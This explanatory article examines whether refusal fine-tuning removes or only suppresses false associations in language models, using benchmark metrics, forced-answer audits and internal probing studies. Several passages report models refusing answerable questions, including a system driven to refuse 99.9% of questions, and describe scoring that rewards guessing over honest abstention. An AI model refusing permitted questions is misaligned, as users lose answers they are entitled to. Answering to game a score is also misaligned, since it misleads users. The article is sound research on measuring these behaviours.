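# Does refusal fine-tuning remove hallucinations or only suppress them, and how can one tell?

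## What refusal fine-tuning does, and what removal and suppression mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of its answers are hallucinations, which are fluent, confident statements that are false or have no basis. One common remedy is refusal fine-tuning, which is further training on examples where the right response is to decline or to say "I don't know". Afterwards the model makes fewer false statements, which is enough for many users.

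It is not enough for someone who will rephrase the questions, alter the model or retrain it for a new purpose. The training may have taught the model to refuse while leaving the source of the false answer in place, in which case the answer can come back. Telling removal from suppression requires some knowledge of how false answers arise in a model.

### How a model stores and produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

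The logits depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. Pretraining sets most of them. The model guesses the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm nudges the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, to get the model to follow instructions, keep to a format or decline certain questions. (Post-training is the umbrella term for everything after pretraining.)

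The model learns statistical links between a subject and the words that tend to accompany it, and these links are spread across its parameters. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that deleting information from a model is therefore nothing like deleting a row from a database, because the model doesn't store each fact as a separate entry.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts an account from earlier work in which a model recalls a fact in roughly three steps. Given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers build up a representation of Obama and his attributes. The middle layers carry that information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. The upper layers then pick out the attribute that fits, which should be Honolulu. But Chicago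 also appears very often with Obama's name, and the same three steps can produce Chicago as his birthplace. This error comes from a false association, which is a link learned in training between a subject and a wrong attribute. The paper calls such errors associated hallucinations, as opposed to unassociated ones, which are in effect guesses.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs, to see how the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing began with questions of grammar. They caution that finding information in a network does not settle what one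 can conclude from it.

### The recipe

The method that later work usually starts from is R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. In its plainest form it goes like this:

1. Put every question in a training set to the pretrained model. One of their sets held 5,575 short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of.
2. Compare each response with the correct answer. Questions the model got right go into a "certain" pile and the rest into an "uncertain" one.
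3. Leave the correct answers attached to the certain questions. For the uncertain ones, replace the answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure" or "It is not known", from a list of sixteen.
4. Fine-tune the model on both piles together, counting only its errors on the answers and not on the wording of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues treat this as a variant, which they call R-Tuning-R. Their main version keeps the correct answer on every question and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure". It therefore also teaches the model the right answers it lacked, so if a false belief fades afterwards, learning those answers may be the reason. In the variant, a relabelled example contains neither the right answer nor the wrong one. If a model had said that the tennis player Blaine Willenborg was born in New York (he was born in Miami), the example would contain only his name, the question and "It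 is not known", with nothing to indicate that New York is wrong.

The behaviour still changes a good deal. With the 13-billion-parameter model LLaMA-13B, the variant answered 44% of test questions from familiar subject areas and got 87% of those right. The same model after ordinary fine-tuning answered every question and got 67% right. On questions with no answer, such as the lifespan of an invented animal, the variant refused at least 97% of the time at every model size. Some of its refusals made false claims, though. It answered that it was "impossible to know" where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he is known to have died in Paris.

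Any audit should examine the sorting step closely, because it determines which hallucinations the training affects. Sorting with an answer key labels a lucky guess as certain. Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting without one, by asking the model each question ten times and labeling the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. This catches guesses well enough, but a strong false association would produce the same wrong answer all ten times, so the method would label it as certain.

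Meta built a related procedure into the post-training of its Llama 3 models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers took a snippet of the pretraining data, had the model write a factual question about it, and sampled several responses to that question. The model then scored the responses for correctness against the snippet and, separately, for how informative they were. When the responses were consistently informative but wrong, the model generated a refusal to use as the training example. This version therefore targets errors that the model repeats with confidence. The stated aim was to get the model to "know what it knows" rather than to add knowledge. The developers also collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics, because the pretraining text is sometimes contradictory or wrong, and checking against a false snippet would mark a false answer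 as correct.

*KARL* (2026) argues that supervised recipes of this kind rely on memorising particular refusal patterns, and that they need new labels for every model because each has different gaps in its knowledge. Much recent work instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and receives a numerical reward for each.

### Refusing for want of an answer, and refusing a harmful request

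Chatbots also decline requests that the developer judges harmful, such as requests for instructions for a weapon. These safety refusals can be worded almost identically to knowledge refusals, in which the model declines because it lacks the answer. But a safety refusal doesn't imply a gap in knowledge, because the developer wants the model to withhold something it may well be able to supply.

Most of what researchers know about the internals of refusal concerns harmful requests, and the findings may not apply to refusals of questions the model can't answer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after post-training and found that nearly the same direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones in both. The direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones had changed, and the one taken from the earlier model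 had only limited effect in the later one. The comparison doesn't show which of these two results would hold more closely for refusals due to lack of knowledge.

### What the training might have changed

When a model stops saying that Obama was born in Chicago, at least three things could have changed: its answer when the question is asked in the ordinary way, its general tendency to guess instead of declining, and its stored false association between Obama and Chicago. The number of false statements falls in all three cases, so that number alone can't show which one changed.

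A model's tendency to guess can change without any change to its parameters. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) varied the instructions that came with each question. The version that produced the most refusals told the model that it preferred saying it didn't know to risking a wrong answer. That instruction did not alter the associations the model had already learned.

Rewards during training also affect how readily a model refuses. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess can only help, and *TIAR* (2026) argues that such scoring encourages models to guess instead of abstaining. If refusing earns 0.05 points, refusal should be worthwhile only when the chance of being right is under 5%. Yet when *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested a fixed reward of that size on search agents (models that look things up before answering), those trained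 from scratch ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. They had stopped answering almost entirely, rather than finding a separate error in memory for each question they refused. In the same paper, supervised training on refusal examples produced too few refusals, with rates stuck at around 10 to 13%.

A refusal also doesn't show that the model lacked the answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models retrieved documents. The models often refused questions they could otherwise have answered, especially when every document was irrelevant, and R-Tuning made this over-refusal worse.

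There is less direct evidence about the stored association. Du and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to map where models store facts. They ran a model on a true statement and a matching false one, copied the activations at a single layer and word position from the true run into the false run, and checked whether the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated above 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. This model's family went through Meta's factuality stage, so the result is suggestive. But the maps are averages over many statements, most of them about which of two numbers is larger or which country a city is in, so a single false association could disappear without noticeably changing them.

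Refusal fine-tuning can make a wrong answer much less likely without changing how likely it is relative to the right one. Suppose a question has only three possible responses, with logits of 5 for the wrong answer, 3 for the right answer and 1 for a refusal. Exponentiating these gives about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2, so the wrong answer has a probability of 148.4/171.2, or 87%. If training raises only the refusal logit, to 8, its exponential becomes about 2,981 and the total about 3,149, so the wrong answer's probability falls to 5%.

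The number of false statements falls by more than nine-tenths. But among the cases where the model still answers, the refusal term drops out of the sum, and the wrong answer takes 148.4 of the remaining 168.5, or 88%, the same share as before. For comparison, the last column below shows a change that instead lowers the wrong answer's logit from 5 to 1 and leaves the refusal's logit at 1.

| | Before training | Refusal logit raised to 8 | Wrong answer's logit lowered to 1 |
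|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 87% | 5% | 11% |
| Right answer | 12% | 1% | 79% |
| Refusal | 2% | 95% | 11% |
| Wrong, among non-refusals | 88% | 88% | 12% |

(Rounding makes some columns add up to 101%.)

In a real model, a refusal runs over many tokens, and training on refusals tends to push down whichever answer was most probable, so the balance between right and wrong answers may also shift. The example proves only that it doesn't have to. The last column does not prove removal, because a later part of the network can cancel what an earlier part still contributes to the logit. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines this in a network simple enough to measure each contribution separately, and shows that a nonlinear output can silence one feature while leaving its neighbour's output intact.

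### Suppression, removal and the never-learned control

Suppression means that the model no longer gives the false answer in normal use but still holds the false association that produced it. Removal means that no test in a stated set finds more of that association in the treated model than in a never-learned control, a model given the same training without the false association. The control is needed because a model can give the false answer without having learned the association. For example, a model that has learned no link between an American politician and Chicago will sometimes name Chicago as the politician's birthplace, because Chicago is a large city.

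The standard for removal comes from machine unlearning, the field that tries to strip the effects of particular training data out of a finished model. In a position paper arguing that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define it formally. Unlearning a subset F of a training set D succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, within a chosen tolerance, from one trained from scratch on D without F. By that standard, they class training a model to say "I don't know" as a change in abstention behaviour, not as deletion. They also note that a lower score on questions about F is not always better, because the retrained model would still get some of them partly right, and a model that refuses them all has become less like it.

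This scheme is hard to apply to hallucinations, because it is often unclear what F would be. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples from removing the whole concept or behaviour they represent. Deleting every page that says Obama was born in Chicago, for example, would still leave thousands of true pages about his life there, which are enough for a model to link him to the city. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with Spiderman, since a model retrained without any copyrighted picture of him might still draw something that looks like him. Retraining is also often prohibitively expensive. The cleanest controls therefore come from experiments that plant an invented falsehood in one copy of a model and leave it out of another, but a finding about a planted falsehood may not hold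 for one that arose from millions of ordinary sentences.

Removal can also be judged only against a particular set of tests, because nobody can try every prompt and every alteration of a model. Yoon and colleagues list what has brought back supposedly forgotten material in unlearning research: paraphrases, other languages, a little extra fine-tuning, direct manipulation of activations, and quantization, the routine rounding of parameters to save memory. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) applied one such test to twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers, by steering the internal features tied to the forgotten class. With most of the methods, the class came back at a high rate, although measures based on output alone could not have distinguished them from real deletion. The study did not test language models, and none of its classifiers had learned to say "I don't know",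 so the result tells us more about the limits of output measures than about the effects of refusal tuning.

A test can also make removal look like suppression. Enough further training will teach any model, including the control, that Obama was born in Chicago, so the return of the false answer is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the control learns it. A usable claim of removal specifies both the comparison and the tests. For example, it might state that the treated model chose Chicago no more often than the control did, both on reworded questions and in forced answers (responses obtained when refusing is not an option). That claim would not cover whether further training could bring the false answer back.

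## Telling fewer errors from fewer answers

The easiest evidence to collect about a refusal-tuned model is its scores before and after tuning on a factual benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with known answers. A grader, usually another language model, marks each response as right, wrong or refused. The scores can improve a great deal even if the model learns nothing, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on the denominator, such as all questions or only those the model answered.

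### Five scores from the same answers

Suppose that out of N questions a model gets c right and i wrong, and refuses a. Five scores are in common use:

- accuracy, c/N
- error rate, i/N
- refusal rate, a/N
- accuracy among attempted questions, c/(c + i)
- hallucination rate, i/(N − c), the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right

The last definition comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. Its denominator includes partly right answers as well as refusals. The name "hallucination rate" is easy to misread, because a model that gets 90 questions in 100 right, gets 8 wrong and refuses 2 has a rate of 80%, although over nine-tenths of its answers are true.

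Here is what refusal fine-tuning might do to a model's scores on 100 questions:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 38 |
| Wrong | 50 | 12 |
| Refused | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy among attempted | 44% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate | 83% | 19% |

Before fine-tuning, the model gave wrong answers to 50 of the 60 questions it did not get right. Afterward, it gave wrong answers to 12 of 62. Fine-tuning added no knowledge, and the model gave two fewer right answers.

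The tuning did make the model much better at choosing when to answer. If it had scattered its 40 extra refusals at random over the 90 questions it used to answer, it would have kept only about 22 of its right answers instead of 38. But none of the five scores measures whether the model still holds the 38 falsehoods it no longer states.

Totals also don't show how many answers changed category. A drop from 40 right answers to 38 could mean that the model lost two, or lost ten and gained eight. An audit therefore needs the response to each question from both runs.

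Real results can be more lopsided than the example. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. They tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one version of the training, the error rate of the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, while its accuracy fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. The share of questions it got neither right nor wrong rose from about 27% to 94%. The model had mostly stopped answering, so the drop in its error rate is not enough to conclude that the training removed its false beliefs.

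On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions whose training portion Wang and colleagues had included in their training data, the same model's accuracy did rise, from 33.7% to 41.2%. So a model can learn to refuse and also learn some answers in the same run. In a second model, MiMo-7B, errors on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps while accuracy barely moved, and accuracy climbed only once the errors had levelled off. Most of the early fall in errors therefore can't have come from learning the right answers.

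### What the AA-Omniscience scores can and cannot tell

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its headline score is 100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions), which runs from −100 to 100, so a refusal counts as 0 and a wrong answer cancels a right one. They acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0 and would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that refused most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

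The hallucination rate is even easier to lower by refusing, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model knew a lot or a little.

By early November 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved to version 1.1 of its benchmark, which drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54). Fable's net score of 46 implies that it got roughly 22% of the questions wrong and left only 10% unanswered or partly answered. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left over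 a third unanswered or partly answered. These results don't show which of the two models holds more false associations.

Comparisons between successive models need the same care. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50%, down from 88% for its predecessor, with accuracy about the same at 53%. If accuracy was exactly equal, errors fell from about 41% of all questions to 24%. This drop accounts for all of the 17-point gain in net score that the company reported.

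The instructions invite the model to admit ignorance, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The scores therefore describe how the model behaves when given an invitation that many real users won't give. The grader also counts a question as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been one of two named philosophers. By that rule, "I'm not sure where Obama was born, but it may have been Chicago" would count as a refusal, although it still contains the false association. Anyone comparing two runs should search the refusals for the old wrong answers.

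### Why ordinary scoring favours a guess

Most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a guess can only help a model's score, however unlikely it is to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that hallucinations survive post-training mainly because of this scoring. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, offered partial credit at best. On this account, developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

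Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 9 points at a 90% threshold and 1 point at a 50% threshold. AA-Omniscience's net score uses the 1-point penalty.

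This account persuasively explains why models answer when they should decline. It also gives a reason to interpret better scores cautiously, because a model could adapt to the new penalties just by changing how confident it must be to answer. OpenAI's accompanying article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. That is correct if a hallucination is something a model outputs, but it leaves open what the model has stored.

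The article illustrates the point with two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model but makes almost three times as many errors. By AA-Omniscience's definition, the hallucination rates would be 99% for o4-mini and 33% for the newer model. Models with similar accuracy can therefore have very different error rates. But these are two different models, not one model before and after refusal fine-tuning, and they may differ in what they learned as well as in how readily they decline to answer. The comparison can't show whether the newer model has fewer false associations or only expresses fewer of them.

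### The Refusal Index

A developer can shift most of these scores without training, by changing the prompt. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* tested five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that urged different degrees of caution. As the models refused more, their accuracy on the questions they attempted rose. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between the most and least cautious runs was about half the average score.

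The paper proposes a measure, the Refusal Index, that should stay the same when only a model's readiness to refuse changes. It is the rank correlation between the model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A value of 1 means that ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order, and 0 means that refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

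A single run gives one response per question and no probabilities, so the method takes two passes:

1. Ask every question with refusal allowed.
2. Ask the refused questions again, with instructions always to give an answer and ten worked examples that each contain one.
3. Sort the questions into four groups, according to whether the model refused in the first pass and whether its actual answer, from whichever pass, was wrong.
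4. Assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly it invites refusal and one for how hard it is, and that the pair follows a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first score passes some threshold and errs when the second passes another.
5. Find the ρ that makes the four counts most likely, and convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

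The tuned model in the example above gave 38 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 50 refusals. If it gets 4 of the refused questions right when forced to answer, its index is about 0.89. If it gets 12 right, the index is about 0.71, because more of the refusals were unnecessary. The first-pass results are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them alone could tell the cases apart.

The index held fairly steady across the four prompts. Its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy among attempted questions and 31% for accuracy, though for one model, Gemma-3-12B, the index's figure was still 23%. The measured values were much lower than in the example, with five models scoring between 0.36 and 0.54 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The index requires many questions to give a stable value, and a model that obeys the instruction to answer.

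A high index means that the model mostly refuses questions it would get wrong, so it must still give wrong answers to those questions when forced. This shows that the refusals are well targeted, but it is not evidence that the hallucinations were removed. It doesn't prove suppression either, because the index records only whether an answer was wrong, not whether the model repeated its old error. If a model used to say that Obama was born in Chicago and now says Denver when forced to answer, the index treats the two errors alike. An audit would need to read the answers from the second pass to tell them apart.

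### When refusal depends on the instruction

A weaker intervention than forbidding refusal can be enough to make refusals disappear. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and half of which gave no such guidance. When they tested it on unanswerable questions without the instruction, its accuracy, meaning the rate at which it declined to answer, was zero.

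The model had learned to follow an instruction about refusing rather than to refuse in general. The training mixture may have encouraged this, since the instruction reliably marked the prompts that called for caution. Because the test questions had no answers, the experiment doesn't show a specific old falsehood coming back. It does show that a refusal can depend on a sentence in the prompt, and can disappear without further training when that sentence is removed. A model like this could do well on AA-Omniscience, which supplies such a sentence, and still hallucinate freely for a user who leaves it out. Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. That is sensible for a product, but it means the product's behaviour is a poor guide to what the model has stored.

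An audit should run its benchmark twice, once with a prompt that invites the model to decline and once with a prompt that doesn't mention declining. If the old errors return in the second run, refusal fine-tuning only suppressed them.

### The forced-answer test

If the model still refuses, the next step is to remove the option to refuse and see how it answers. The test tracks particular wrong answers, so it starts before the tuning, when the auditor puts each question to the original model many times and records every response. Some questions will produce the same wrong answer nearly every time, and others will produce a scatter of different answers. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

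A scatter like that suggests the model was guessing, in which case there is no particular false association to look for afterwards. Such cases should be common. Kalai and colleagues argue that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share a pretrained model gets wrong should be at least as large as the share that appears only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong, even if every page in the training text is correct. The forced-answer test is therefore informative mainly for questions with a stable wrong answer.

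After the tuning, the auditor asks those questions again in several ways:

- A direct instruction to answer, as in the second pass of the Refusal Index. That method's grader marks any remaining refusal as an error. An audit should record it as a refusal, or stubborn refusals will look like surviving falsehoods.
- Multiple choice, with the right answer, the old wrong answer and some equally plausible wrong ones, and no option to decline. The order should change from one trial to the next, in case the model favours a position in the list.
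- Reworded questions and unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama's birthplace is the city of". If the training taught the model to refuse questions in a certain form, a different form may avoid the refusal.
- Repeated sampling of all of these, because an answer that returns three times in ten is easy to miss in a single try.

The result to report is how often the old wrong answer comes back, not how often the model is wrong. Multiple choice makes a return more likely because the old answer is one of the options. A return in a free response is stronger evidence of suppression, because the model has to produce the answer itself.

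### What counts as a return

The most common mistake with this test is to treat every return of the old answer as proof that the model kept it. A model forced to answer will guess, and some guesses are popular. Suppose the model from the previous section, which wrongly placed the birth of the tennis player Blaine Willenborg in New York, names New York in 9 of 20 forced samples after refusal fine-tuning. If a never-learned control names New York in 7 of 20, because it is an obvious guess for an American, the excess is 2 in 20, which could easily be chance. If the control names it once in 20, the 9 returns are strong evidence that something of the old link remains. With four-way multiple choice, even a model that picks at random will choose the old wrong answer a quarter of the time.

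Conversely, comparing the tuned model with the original model's recorded errors can overstate how many errors fine-tuning removed. The auditor chose these questions because the original model gave a particular wrong answer to each, and some of those answers were partly due to chance. The original model would not repeat all of them if asked again, especially under a new prompt. The auditor should therefore put the same forced questions to the original model, the tuned model and the control.

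If the test covers the 38 errors that vanished in the example, the original model might repeat its old answer on 30 of them under identical forced prompts, while the tuned model gives that answer on 19 and the control on 6. The tuned model's excess over the control is then 13 questions, or 34 percentage points. With so few questions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 15 to 54 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The original model's excess was 24 questions, so a little over half of the effect remains after tuning. Reporting only that the old answer "came back in half of cases" would ignore the 6 that any comparable model might have guessed.

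Hallucinations that arose naturally seldom have a true never-learned control. A rough substitute is to ask the tuned model about similar subjects for which it never had the false link, such as other little-known American tennis players born outside New York, and count how often it still says New York. This measures how common the guess is, but it can't account for anything specific to Willenborg's name.

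A clear excess over a good control is evidence of suppression. Finding no excess is much weaker evidence of removal, because the training may have made that one answer less likely when someone asks for the fact directly, while the link still affects answers to indirect questions.

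## Which hallucinations refusal training reaches

Refusal training catches guesses far more easily than it catches false associations, and a guess leaves no stable wrong answer to recover with a forced-answer test. An auditor who samples newly refused questions at random may therefore test almost only guesses, see no old answers return, and wrongly conclude that the training removed false associations. To avoid this, the auditor has to sort the errors by cause before sampling.

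### Sorting errors by cause

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) sort hallucinations by whether the model holds the right answer in its parameters. They found that a model often answers wrongly even when it does. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar division by behaviour. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training, and a "confabulation" if nothing short of retraining corrects it.

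This helps in choosing a remedy, because a model that learns to refuse questions it could have answered becomes less useful. But it doesn't show where the wrong answer came from, because a model can store both the correct link between Obama and Honolulu and a false one between Obama and Chicago.

Hallucinations can also be sorted by the model's confidence. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. When they measured confidence by the probability of the generated words, delusions made up about a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on TriviaQA. When they asked the model to state its confidence, the share rose above 60%, so the category depends heavily on the measure. Confidence is also not a very good sign of whether a model knows the answer. *HACK*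 (2025) reports that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer.

Whether refusal training removes a hallucination depends on whether the wrong answer came from a learned link to the subject, as it does in associated hallucinations but not in unassociated ones. Confidence is a poor proxy for this link, because a model can be confident in a stock answer it would give about anybody.

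### Separating associations from guesses

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, a version of the paper that supplied the Obama example, devised a way to measure the link directly. They took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, each giving a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out nationality, which a model can often guess from a name, and places, where a city and a state might both be right. (Obama's birthplace would therefore not have qualified.) They then labelled each answer from two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, as follows:

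1. Give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is", and record its answer and its output probabilities.
2. Check the answer against the database, using a second language model as judge where simple matching fails.
3. Run the sentence again while blocking attention from the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism that carries information between word positions, so the model now has to finish the sentence without drawing on whom it is about.
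4. Measure how far the output probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no outcome in common.
5. Take the average shift for correct answers as a threshold. A wrong answer with a larger shift counts as an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer as an unassociated one.

| Model | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
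|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors, and they were mostly about well-known people. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of the model's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For the most viewed subjects, the associated share rose to 14%. The model's answers on a benchmark of obscure facts will therefore be largely guesses, however many questions the benchmark has.

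Inside the model, associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. Information flowed just as strongly from the subject's name to the end of the sentence, and the model put most of its probability on a few candidates. In unassociated hallucinations, the flow was weaker and the model spread its probability over many plausible names.

The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations, with probes on the activations and with simpler signals. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These are the results for LLaMA:

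| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agreed scored about 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones. This confirms the weakness of the R-Tuning version that sorts questions by how much the answers vary.

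The labels are less precise than the table of counts makes them look. The threshold is an average, so many correct answers, perhaps half, fall below it. A wrong answer can therefore depend on the subject as much as an ordinary correct answer does and still count as unassociated, so 16% may well be too low. However, a large shift shows only that the name affected the answer. A model that guesses a father's surname from his child's will depend heavily on the name without having learned anything about the family.

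The gap in detection scores is also partly a result of how the examples were labeled. The labels come from a measure of the subject's influence on the output, and that influence also shapes the activations the probes read. A score of 0.69 is well short of reliable but better than chance, so the data don't fully support the flat denial in the paper's title.

### Training on each kind

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of each model to refuse. They trained one copy on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. They trained another on 1,000 associated hallucinations and the same number of correct answers. They tested the copies on 200 new questions of each kind and counted a response as a refusal if it matched one of their ten refusal templates.

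The LLaMA copy trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new unassociated cases, but only 28% of associated ones (56 of 200). It refused about as many of the questions that the original model got right (59 of 200, or 29.5%). Learning to refuse guesses therefore made the model no more likely to refuse questions that led to associated hallucinations than questions it could answer correctly.

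The model copy trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new associated cases and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues explain this by how similar the model's activations are across examples. When the model guesses, little information about the subject reaches the end of the sentence, so its activations there are fairly similar across subjects. The model can learn to refuse whenever it is in that state, and this generalizes to new guesses. Associated hallucinations don't share such a state, because each one carries information about its own subject, and their activations overlap with those of correct answers.

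*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes a related conflict in another model, LLaMA-3-8B-instruct. The model's activations for questions that the training data marked for refusal were close to its activations for questions marked for an answer. According to the paper, this overlap led the model to refuse questions it could have answered.

If the rates from the first copy held across all 12,293 questions, and nothing else changed, LLaMA's errors would fall by 73%, from 8,787 to about 2,340. But nearly three-quarters of the associated hallucinations would remain, and their share of the remaining errors would rise from 16% to 43%. Of the roughly 6,450 errors replaced by refusals, only about 390 would be associated hallucinations. An auditor who randomly sampled 50 of the replaced errors would expect to find about three associated ones, too few to support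 any conclusion about false associations.

### Heavier training

Cheang and colleagues got the 33% figure after light training, a single pass over 2,000 examples with QLoRA, which freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small set of added ones. More training might do better, and Xu and colleagues provide some evidence for this.

They fine-tuned models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions for two passes, replacing wrong answers with "I don't know", and varied the proportion of these examples from 10% to 90%. The table shows the share of test questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused afterwards. The last column is estimated from the other columns and the original model's accuracy of 69%.

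| "I don't know" share of training data | Confident errors | Other errors | All questions | Previously correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 44% | 17% | about 7% |
| 30% | 55% | 82% | 41% | about 27% |
| 50% | 73% | 91% | 57% | about 45% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 93% | about 93% |

Refusal training reached a smaller share of confident errors at every setting, but it did reach some. At 30%, the model refused just over half of the questions it had confidently gotten wrong and roughly a quarter of those it used to get right. The training therefore distinguished between the two to some extent, but the loss of correct answers was large. By 90%, the model was refusing nearly everything.

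These results are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues, because the two teams classified errors differently. Some of the confident errors probably had no link to their subject, and refusal training may have worked mainly on those. But the results count against the claim that refusal training can't work on stubborn errors at all. A low refusal rate on associated hallucinations may be partly due to limited training.

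### Surnames and invented people

False associations can form even when every sentence in the training data is true. Xu and colleagues trained a model on 30,271 correct answers about fictional entities, and it still answered 206 questions confidently but wrongly. On average, the training data contained 27 very similar questions for each of these, all with the same answer, which the model had apparently carried over. When the researchers removed training questions that resembled the failed ones or shared their answers, and retrained the model, confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of the total.

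Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, made this kind of carry-over adjustable. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They also linked surnames to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, which set the strength of the link, a person's attribute was the one linked to their surname, and otherwise it was picked at random from all the possible values.

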